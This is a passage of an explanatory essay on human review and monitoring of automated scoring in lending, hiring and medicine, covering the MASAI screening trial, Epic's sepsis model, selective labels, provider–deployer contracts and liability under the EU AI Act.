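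The study's main weakness is that Chatrath and colleagues assumed the reviewers' accuracy instead of measuring it. They also held it constant, although they acknowledge that a routing rule may send people harder cases than average, so clinicians could do worse on those cases than their general record suggests. As a useful partial remedy, the study calculates the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each arrangement would still meet its target. For a target of 76%, this was 69% with Opus 5 and 89% with GPT-5.6-Luna. A hospital that doesn't know how accurate its reviewers are would be much safer with the lower requirement.

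The study also shows why a deployer should ask a provider about more than accuracy. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach the 76% accuracy target with reviewers who were 90% accurate, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones more clearly. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values and could not reach the target unless people reviewed every case.

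Chatrath and colleagues also tried a cruder rule, which sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a clinician and applied the confidence threshold only to the others. It needed slightly less review on average (48.9% against 53.0%), although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. Indeterminate verdicts were right only about half the time, so the type of verdict was itself a good sign that a verdict might be wrong. A deployer that knows where its model is weak may not need a sophisticated measure of uncertainty.

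### The MASAI trial

Researchers have tested selective review on real patients in breast screening. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, ran within Sweden's national screening programme and enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022. The provider was ScreenPoint Medical, a Dutch company whose software scores each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Radiologists at a single unit in Malmö read the scans.

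The trial randomly assigned women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one read each scan that scored 1 to 9. These radiologists could see the score, and for scans that scored 8 to 10, they could also see marks on suspicious areas after first looking at the scan without them.

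Showing people the score before they decide invites automation bias. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that they wanted to use this bias. They hoped that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring scans and look harder at high-scoring ones.

Lång and colleagues analysed the first 80,033 women. The AI-supported group needed 46,345 readings, 44.3% fewer than the control group's 83,231. They estimated rather than measured the time saved, putting it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 readings an hour. This implies about 160 hours of reading a month. With 120 productive hours a month, the saving would be just over six months.

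The scores sorted the scans very effectively:

| Score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans read per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

At 50 readings an hour, radiologists spent about 100 hours on the lowest band for each cancer they found there, compared with about four hours in the middle band. MASAI didn't test leaving the lowest band unread, though it contained three-quarters of the scans. Lång and colleagues preferred to leave the final decision with radiologists, partly because the legal position of AI as a sole reader was uncertain. Spending 100 hours to find one cancer could be worthwhile where there are enough radiologists, but probably not where women are waiting months for a scan.

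The table also shows why it is risky to plan staffing from a provider's scale. ScreenPoint had calibrated the software to give each score to about a tenth of scans, but only 7.2% of the scans in this group scored 10. A unit with a different population could have more second readings than it planned for.

The full trial randomised 105,934 women. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. Finding more cancers isn't always beneficial, since some would never have caused harm. In the earlier analysis, radiologists found 60 in situ cancers (which haven't spread into surrounding tissue) in the AI-supported group and 38 in the control group. Lång and colleagues said overdiagnosis was a possible concern.

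Interval cancers are a better test of what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. It did not show that AI support lowers the rate, because the difference could easily be due to chance.

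Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

MASAI is strong evidence that an organisation can remove a lot of review without missing more, but it doesn't show that review is unnecessary. At least one radiologist read every scan, so only the second reading was selective. Radiologists in the AI-supported group had fewer colleagues checking their work, but they also had the AI's scores and marks. Without that help, single reading might have missed more cancers. Nearly all the radiologists were also experienced. Of the 16, 14 had worked in breast imaging for more than five years, and only those with more than two years' experience could read a scan alone.

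### Infeasible for whom, and at what price

As with Travel Predict, a deployer's workload can't be inferred from the provider's. Suppose the 2,000,000 monthly cases are loan applications that a provider scores for 40 lenders. The provider would need 833 reviewers to read them all. Each lender receives only 50,000. If it refuses 30%, six or seven people could read all 15,000 refusals at 3 minutes each. If it reviewed only the 2,000 refusals closest to its cut-off, it would need less than one full-time reviewer.

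Reviewing every refusal across the 40 lenders would still take about 250 people. But this is 70% less work than reviewing everything, and the lenders would do it. They earn interest on the loans and can phone an applicant about a missing payslip, while the provider usually can't do either.

When people are harmed by being selected, reviewers can have even fewer cases to check. A bank that plans to freeze 1,000 accounts a month on suspicion of fraud can review them all beforehand in 50 hours. Like the lender, the bank can ignore most of the cases that made review look impossible.

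An organisation that calls manual review infeasible can also mean that it is infeasible with its current staff. Five reviewers can read 12,000 cases a month, or 0.6% of 2,000,000. An organisation with five reviewers is right that it can't review 2%, but it chose how many to employ. Deadlines are often choices too. A lender that advertises a decision in 60 seconds makes careful review impossible, but it could have advertised a decision by the next morning. The shortage of radiologists is different, because no single hospital can end it by spending more this year.

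One way to test the claim that manual review is infeasible is to ask the organisation what review would cost per case and how much it saves per case by automating. If a lender saves $40 per application and review would cost $2.08, then review is feasible and the lender prefers to keep the money. That preference may be reasonable, but the lender should have to defend it.

The best reply is that expensive review can make a useful service disappear. If a lender earns $15 on a $300 loan and a 15-minute review costs about $10.40, less than $5 remains to cover defaults and other costs. The lender might raise its minimum loan to $2,000, and people who needed $300 would have to go without or borrow from a worse lender. Similarly, a screening programme that requires two readers for every scan may have to invite women less often. The people whom review was meant to protect could end up worse off, and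 a count of wrong decisions wouldn't include them.

Cost is a good argument against reviewing every loan, but a weak one against reviewing a small sample. If the small lender spent the same 15 minutes reviewing one loan in 50, the cost would average about 21 cents a loan. A lender that can't afford that is probably relying on its borrowers to bear the consequences of its mistakes. When an organisation says review would ruin it, a regulator should ask for the figures, because usually only the organisation has seen its accounts.

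### Questions for deciding

An organisation could work through the decision in this order:

1. Does a wrong decision mainly hurt the people above the cut-off or those below it, and how many such cases does the deployer itself have each month? This number goes into the staffing formula, not the provider's total.
2. Can the organisation undo a wrong decision before it does serious damage? If so, reviewers can work after the decision, and the deadline is much looser.
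3. Do reviewers know anything that the model doesn't, and do they pass the break-even condition on past cases? If not, more review will make decisions worse, and the money would do more good in a better model or a proper appeals process.
4. How long does a competent review of a difficult case take? The organisation should time some, because a guess will probably be too low.
5. How many reviewers does that require, can the organisation find people with the right skills, and what would each review cost compared with the harm it could prevent?
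6. If full review is out of reach, which routing rule would catch the most harmful mistakes, and how large a random sample does the organisation need to check the cases that the rule leaves out?
7. If even selective review is impossible, can the organisation limit the damage another way, for example by capping the amount at stake or slowing the service down? If it can't, and a mistake could do serious harm, it shouldn't automate the decision.

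## What supervisors can detect and change across two organisations

When staff review only 2% of cases, an organisation depends on statistics calculated over many cases to find out what is going wrong in the other 98%. This is called aggregate monitoring. It is harder with two organisations, because the provider knows how the model works, the deployer knows what happened to the people the model scored, and most of the useful statistics require both kinds of information.

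### What aggregate monitoring measures

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Of 1,000 borrowers with a predicted 10% chance of default, about 100 should default. If 200 do, the bank has twice as many defaults as it planned for, even if the model still ranks borrowers correctly by risk. Error rates measure how often decisions are wrong, so they depend on the deploying bank's cut-off as well as on the model.

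Calibration and error rates have to wait for outcomes. Drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or scores, shows up sooner. Some banks track it with the population stability index, according to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which an American nonprofit developed in discussions with banks. The index sorts cases into bands and compares the share in each band now (a) with the share in an earlier reference period (e):

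PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Suppose the share of applicants with low scores rises from 20% to 30%, the share with high scores falls from 30% to 20%, and the other 50% still have middling scores. The population stability index is about 0.08, and a common rule of thumb treats anything under 0.1 as stable. But if the bank approves only high scorers, its approval rate has fallen by a third. A bank should therefore also watch the share of cases that pass its cut-off. The index can also raise too many alarms. FinRegLab notes that a machine learning model may have thousands of inputs, and that tracking each one makes staff investigate changes that barely affect the scores.

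Supervisors can split any of these figures by age, sex or race. They can also count overrides and appeals, which sometimes reveal a fault before the outcomes do. For example, a jump in successful appeals from one town may mean that data from a local court has stopped arriving.

| Measure | What the provider usually holds | What the deployer usually holds |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Scores | Outcomes for the people it accepted |
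| Error rates | Scores, but often not the cut-off | Decisions, and outcomes for the people it accepted |
| Drift in inputs | Training data and the data it scores now | The fields it collected itself |
| Drift in scores | Scores for all its clients | Scores for its own cases |
| Differences between groups | Scores, rarely group membership | Decisions, some outcomes, sometimes group membership |
| Overrides and appeals | Disputes about its data | Overrides, complaints and reversals |

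If scores suddenly fall at one lender, the model may have a fault, or the lender may have run an advertisement that attracted riskier applicants. The provider can check whether scores also fell at its other clients, but only the lender knows about the advertisement.

Sometimes neither organisation has data on applicants' race and gender. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), which audited a fintech lender using data on 125,345 loan applicants, estimated both statistically. Measured differences between groups then partly reflect errors in those estimates.

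### Outcomes that nobody observes

A bank can find out whether applicants repay only by lending to them. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, where a "label" is the outcome a model predicts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that the problem also arises in bail decisions, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date.

Suppose a lender receives 50,000 applications a month, accepts 35,000 and refuses 15,000. It can count defaults among the 35,000, but its records would look the same whether 600 or 6,000 of the refused applicants would have repaid. The error rate therefore leaves out wrongful refusals, and a lender can make it look better by refusing more people.

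Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example, adapted here to loans. A lender knows the outcomes for a quarter of applicants, half of whom repaid. One model predicts that everyone repays and another that nobody does, so each is wrong about half of the known cases. If all the other applicants would have repaid, the first model is wrong about 12.5% of all applicants and the second about 87.5%. If none would have, the figures are reversed. The lender's records are the same in both cases, so keeping them for more years wouldn't show which model is more accurate.

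To get further, the lender has to assume something about the people it refused. Mansouri limits how far the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and hidden cases with the same recorded characteristics. If 90% of accepted applicants of a certain type repay, the odds are 9 to 1. If the odds can differ by a factor of two in either direction, between about 82% and 95% of similar refused applicants would repay. The lender has to justify the factor of two with evidence from outside its own records, but others can see the assumption and dispute it.

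Retraining can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which the model accepts only people who turn out well. Each new round of training data then contains only successes, which pushes the model's single parameter to its maximum. A provider that retrains on outcomes from its clients should therefore find out how those clients chose whom to accept.

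Comparisons between groups have the same gap. A supervisor can calculate the shares of men and women accepted without knowing any outcomes, but can't work out how wrongful refusals differ between the two groups from data on accepted people alone, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out.

### Finding wrongful refusals

The most direct remedy is to accept a random sample of the people the rule would refuse. Suppose the lender gives $5,000 loans to 300 of its 15,000 refused applicants. If 30% default at a loss of $3,000 each, it loses $270,000. If the other 210 pay $600 each in interest, it recovers $126,000. The lender spends a net $144,000 and learns the repayment rate among refused applicants to within about five percentage points. The trial also leaves 90 people with a default on their records, a harm that doesn't appear in the lender's accounts.

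Smaller loans would cost less, but people who repay $1,000 may not be able to repay $5,000. The lender could also limit the trial to applicants just below the cut-off. That would help it decide whether to move the cut-off, but it would learn nothing about people with very low scores.

Loan officers' overrides are a poor substitute for accepting applicants at random. If an officer approves a low scorer after hearing a good explanation for a missed payment, that borrower's success is weak evidence about low scorers who have no such explanation. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this as an added difficulty, since the person who made the decision may have seen information that the algorithm lacks.

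Because a court can't release dangerous defendants at random to test a model, researchers can use disagreements between decision-makers instead. The bail study did this by comparing strict and lenient judges.

In other settings, another organisation has the outcome. A hospital may not know what happened to a patient who later went elsewhere, and linking the two hospitals' records would fill the gap. A refused loan is different because the outcome never happened. The lender could ask a credit bureau whether the applicant repaid another lender, but that loan may have been smaller or cheaper. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) follows the market after an automated trading program rejects a trade, which has a similar limitation because the trade itself might have moved the price. Lenders also use reject inference, which estimates the missing outcomes from accepted applicants, but the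 same study describes it as valid only under narrow conditions.

An audit of refused cases costs far less than a lending trial. Rereading 300 files for 15 minutes each takes 75 hours, or about $3,100 for reviewers who cost $5,000 a month. The audit can uncover a wrong entry or a misapplied filter, but it can't show who would have repaid. I would do the audit first, since errors in the files are cheap to fix, and then use random acceptance to learn about repayment.

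Choosing which hidden outcomes to recover can reduce uncertainty more than recovering them at random. In experiments that hid known loan repayments, Mansouri recovered about 16% of the hidden outcomes, choosing those that would most narrow the possible range of a model's largest losses. This typically removed 61% of the uncertainty from missing outcomes, compared with 16% when he chose at random. The method assumes a limit on how different the hidden cases are, so a lender still needs some randomly chosen cases to check that limit.

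FinRegLab describes a gentler option, in which a bank runs a second model only on applicants its main model has declined. Some of them then get a loan, and the bank sees outcomes it would otherwise never see. But only applicants the second model rates well get loans, so the bank still doesn't know how the rest would have turned out.

### How many cases, and how soon

If a supervisor checks a random sample of n cases and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/n. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a supervisor therefore needs about 300 randomly sampled cases without an error.

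That limit applies only to the sampled population as a whole. If a group makes up 2% of customers, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of its members, and six correct decisions are compatible with an error rate as high as 39%. To establish the 1% limit for each of ten groups, the supervisor needs about 3,000 cases, 300 from each. At 10 minutes a case, reviewing them would take 500 hours.

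Even good systems often fail this test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 300 will contain at least one error 78% of the time. With one error, the supervisor needs a total of about 475 cases to support the same 1% limit. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 60%, then 300 cases in which they found no errors support a limit of about 1.7%.

Delay matters as much as sample size:

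extra errors = decisions per month × rise in the error rate × months until someone acts

If a system makes 2,000,000 decisions a month and its error rate rises from 1% to 2%, a supervisor who notices only after a month is too late to prevent 20,000 extra errors. A supervisor who acts after a week would limit the extra errors to about 4,600, while one who reviews the system quarterly could let through 60,000.

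More frequent reports need more data. Suppose staff audit 500 random decisions a week. They should find about five errors in a normal week and ten after the error rate doubles. If ten or more errors trigger an alarm, it will go off in about 3% of normal weeks, but only just over half of the weeks after the change. To detect the change more reliably, the organisation could audit more cases, accept more false alarms or combine several weeks of data.

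When outcomes are slow to arrive, supervisors can track something that happens earlier. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking how well a model of 30-day survival predicts survival to day five. A lender could similarly watch for missed first payments, although this wouldn't help with people it refused.

### The Epic sepsis model

American hospitals are an unusually well-documented example of deployers setting the cut-offs for a provider's score. By 2021, 56% of the country's hospitals and health systems used electronic health record software from Epic Systems. Epic's sepsis model estimates which patients are developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. The model updates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

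Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The test measured AUROC, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't, which would be 0.5 if scores were random. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

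With a cut-off of 6, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified just 183 sepsis cases in which the patient hadn't received timely antibiotics, where an alert could have helped most.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. Epic used billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said the model therefore predicted sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. He said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't useful to hospitals, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic replied that a higher cut-off would reduce false positives and suit doctors and nurses, as Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests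 Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports. That is true, but it would also have missed even more sepsis cases.

The pandemic then tested whether hospitals could respond to drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, when nurses reported that there were too many. The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker. The rise in alerts showed that something had changed, but the study didn't measure whether the extra alerts were wrong.

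Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had retrained it. They worked out the cut-off that each would need to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUROC | Cut-off needed | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
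|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version performed better than the first at every site; the first version's results ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But with these cut-offs, a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan or Oregon and not at the other two sites. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss far more sepsis than it expected.

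The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using early scores for patients without a blood count, so the study excluded people who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the share caught from 60% to about 42%.

A model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a retrained copy of the second version at Mass General Brigham. The same scores gave an AUROC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 under three standard definitions of sepsis. A provider and a hospital could therefore report different AUROCs for the same model without either making a mistake.

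In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the standard version at Tufts Medicine in Boston, using the cut-off of 25 that Epic recommends for an initial evaluation. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 and raised six false alerts for every true one when judged by each patient's highest score. Its AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when each score was judged separately, which is how staff receive alerts. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that mattered.

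The cut-off also affected age groups differently. It caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34, although the AUROC was higher for the younger group (0.87 against 0.75). The model ranked young patients well, but their scores seldom reached 25. The fairness audit in the four-system study reported AUROCs and typical scores for each group, which wouldn't reveal this problem. However, the younger group had only 54 sepsis cases, so the true share caught could plausibly be from a quarter to a half.

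Once staff act on alerts, outcomes become hard to interpret. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert counts as false. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes this as a general obstacle to monitoring medical models after launch. The bias can also favour the model. The four-system study's definition of sepsis required cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order them could count as correct partly for that reason. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays high, and that a falling AUROC can reflect better treatment.

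Mass General Brigham and Tufts avoided this by running the model silently, with its scores hidden from clinicians. DBS ran its money-laundering filter alongside its existing system before relying on it. The researchers in the four-system study would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A deployer should therefore run its silent test before staff rely on a model.

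### Acting on a warning

Changing the cut-off is usually the quickest response, and the deployer can do it alone. It can correct for scores that have become too high or too low for everyone, but it can't repair a model that ranks people badly, because any change that reduces missed cases increases false alarms, and vice versa.

Reverting to an earlier version helps when an update caused the problem. The provider has to keep the old version available, and the deployer has to restore the cut-off that went with it. Reverting would probably not have helped in April 2020, when the patients had changed and the model had not.

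Either organisation can usually pause a system, but the deployer has to deal with the consequences. It needs staff who can still do the work themselves, or a simpler rule to fall back on. An organisation that has never rehearsed a pause may find that it can't work without the system.

Correcting past decisions takes the most preparation. Suppose the supervisor discovers the 20,000 extra errors at the end of the month. If a broken data feed caused them, the provider can repair the data, recalculate the scores and list everyone who would now fall on the other side of the cut-off. Researchers have recalculated Allegheny County's faulty child-welfare scores, for example. If nobody knows the cause, staff would have to reread all 2,000,000 cases, which would take 100,000 hours at three minutes each.

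Recalculating requires a record of each case's inputs, score, model version, cut-off, filters and any override. The provider typically has the first three and the deployer the rest, so they need a shared case number to join their records. Recalculation can also identify people wrongly refused because of bad data, even though nobody observed their outcomes.

Someone also has to be responsible for responding to warnings. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found that the proposed tools rarely connect warnings from a running system to accountable people. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study in which only about 9% of healthcare models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for post-launch monitoring.

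A plan should set its triggers before anyone has a reason to explain away a bad figure. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example that requires a new validation if the AUROC falls below 0.72 or the prevalence of the condition shifts by more than 10%. Those triggers are clear, but the example calls for reviewing calibration and group AUROCs only once a quarter, which would be far too slow for a system making 2,000,000 decisions a month.

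### What the two organisations need to agree

FinRegLab advises banks to establish what a provider will disclose before they choose one, because providers differ widely. Some routinely supply detailed reports on their models and tests, while others withhold most of this to protect their intellectual property. Its list of questions includes how the provider reports monitoring results and announces updates. A workable contract needs at least four terms:

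- **Notice of model changes.** The provider should announce an update early enough for the deployer to run both versions on the same cases and choose a new cut-off. The contract should define which changes count, including new data sources and changes to the scale of the score. An urgent security fix may have to come first and the notice afterwards.
- **Outcome data returned to the provider.** Without it, the provider can't check calibration. Monthly counts may be enough: for each band of scores, how many people the deployer accepted and how many of them defaulted, split by model version and, where lawful, by group. Counts reveal less about individuals than full records do. Both organisations must use the same definition of the outcome, or they will repeat the dispute over Epic's 0.63.
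- **Audit access.** The deployer, or an independent auditor if the provider has trade secrets to protect, should be able to test the model on chosen cases and see past validation results. The provider also needs to know the deployer's cut-off and override rates, since a good model can produce bad decisions. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* asks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get changes made.
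- **Who may stop the system.** Each organisation should name a person who can pause its part without the other's consent, and state what happens to waiting cases. A provider that withdraws a score from 40 lenders at once can halt lending for thousands of people, so it should warn them first unless the score is doing more damage than the halt would. The deployer shouldn't have to pay a penalty for pausing, because a supervisor who expects one will wait for more evidence.

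A small bank may have little power to demand these terms from a large provider. According to FinRegLab, American regulators allow banks to pool their checks on suppliers, within the limits of competition law. Pooling would also help when each lender has few customers in a particular group. If each of 40 lenders audits eight randomly chosen cases from the same group, together they have 320, enough to test the 1% limit across all of them. They should still compare results by lender, since a cut-off may be wrong for one lender even if it works for the other 39.

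## Who answers for a harmful decision

A provider and a deployer can agree by contract on who supplies which data and who may stop the system, but the people being scored are not party to that contract. Someone who wrongly loses a job or a loan needs to know who has to put the mistake right.

People usually hold someone responsible for a harm if that person could have foreseen and prevented it. In bulk scoring, the model provider and the deploying institution each have part of the knowledge and part of the control. Either can truthfully say that it couldn't have prevented the harm alone, even when the two together could have.

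### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it becomes hard to say who is responsible for the result. He preferred to judge each official by what that person had contributed. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that can punish people for things they couldn't have known about, and blaming the organisation as a whole, because that excuses everyone in it.

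The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and "ownership without liability", in which companies claim property rights over software but disclaim responsibility for what it does. SCHUFA's original position, that its method was a trade secret and its clients made the decisions, comes close to the last of these.

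When many people contribute to a decision, there is a danger that nobody answers for it. The wrong person can also be made to answer, as the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the companies behind it.

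One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on their panel had gone out, but the light only showed that the control system had sent the signal to close. They then cut back the emergency cooling water. They received much of the blame, although their instruments were misleading.

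A bank employee who confirms 200 automated refusals a day could be blamed if a regulator later finds that the refusals were discriminatory, because the employee's name is on every file. The files don't record the provider's choice of training data or the manager's decision to allow two minutes per case. Supervisors over the loop could also be blamed if they are formally in charge of a model but receive only a monthly accuracy figure.

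Elish's argument still leaves some blame with a reviewer who had the time, information and power to stop a bad decision but let it through. Her cases are a few well-known accidents, so they can't show how often the wrong person is blamed. But they suggest a simple check for any organisation that names a human overseer, which is to compare what that person could have changed with what they would be blamed for.

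### Three ways to divide responsibility

The simplest arrangement is for the deployer to answer for everything. The person harmed can then complain to the organisation that turned them down, without finding out which suppliers it used. The deployer also chose the model and can test it on its own cases. But it may have to pay for faults it had no means of finding. A small lender that buys scores from a dominant bureau can't inspect the model and may have no alternative. And if the provider never pays, it has less reason to fix a fault that harms a few people at each of 40 lenders.

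Alternatively, each organisation could answer for what it controls. The provider would be responsible for the model and its data, and the deployer for the cut-off, the filters and the reviewers. This fits most people's idea of fairness, but the person harmed would have to prove which part failed, using evidence that the two organisations hold.

Some harms also have no single cause. Suppose an employer shortlists applicants who score at least 0.65. A faulty update by the model provider lowers older applicants' scores by 0.05, so one applicant gets 0.67 instead of 0.72. In the same week, the employer raises its cut-off to 0.70 without checking the effect on older applicants, and she misses the shortlist. She would have made it if only one of these changes had happened, so the provider and the employer can each correctly say that their own change would not have excluded her without the other's.

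Under joint liability, the person harmed could claim her whole loss from either the model provider or the deploying institution, and the one that paid could recover a share from the other. Article 82 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already imposes this kind of liability when several organisations are responsible for damage from the same unlawful processing.

Suppose a woman loses $50,000 because of an employer's decision, and a court puts 70% of the fault on the model provider, which has gone bankrupt, and 30% on the employer. If each company owes only its own share, she gets $15,000 from the employer. Under joint liability, the employer pays her the full $50,000, including the provider's $35,000 share.

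That is the best objection to joint liability, and it applies equally to a solvent provider that must pay for a bankrupt client's misuse and might then raise its prices or turn away small clients. Joint liability still seems the best of the three when both the score and the deployer's rule contributed to the harm. The two companies chose to work together and could have insured themselves or negotiated over the risk, while the applicant could do none of this. But a provider should have a defence if its score was sound and the client used it for something the contract prohibited.

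### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act mostly gives each organisation duties over what it controls. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that filter job applications or assess creditworthiness. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, meaning those that aren't part of a product such as a lift or a medical device.

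Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system where that is technically feasible, such as a way to reverse an output or stop the system. It identifies others for the deployer to carry out, which might include a second review of certain refusals. In both cases, the provider has to work out before the sale what supervision its system needs.

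The provider must also enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard that output when necessary and remain aware of automation bias. An overseer who is aware of this bias may still rely too heavily on the output, and the Act doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, human-over-the-loop oversight can be enough if it suits the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

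Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must monitor the system, inform the provider of relevant problems, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them.

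The weak point in these duties is that Article 26 doesn't mention review time. A bank could train its reviewers well, give them full authority and then assign each of them 300 files a day. A regulator could argue that this isn't the "necessary support", but it couldn't cite a numerical limit in the law.

Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If a bank used a travel-prediction score to decide who gets a loan, it would take on the provider's duties for a model it didn't build and perhaps can't inspect. Moving a cut-off within a range the provider planned for shouldn't make the deployer a provider, because a change is a substantial modification only if the provider didn't foresee it in its original assessment.

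Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, including those that only perform a preparatory task for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things like someone's work, finances, health or behaviour. Sorting incoming documents by type probably isn't profiling, but predicting whether someone will repay a loan is, so the provider of a repayment score can't claim the exemption on the grounds that its client makes the final decision.

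Under the AI Act, a company that supplies credit scores has the provider's duties however its clients use the scores. This rule avoids much of the difficulty in the SCHUFA litigation, where courts had to determine how heavily a bank relied on the score.

The EU AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it gives a wrongly rejected applicant no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. A new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data. Someone who loses a job offer or a loan would have to rely on other law, such as the GDPR or national rules against discrimination.

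### Mobley v. Workday

The most direct test of a provider's liability is a US lawsuit against Workday, which sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

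Mobley's main claim is disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a hiring practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Mobley has to identify the practice and prove that it caused a significant disparity. He also has to show that laws written mainly for employers apply to a company that sells them software.

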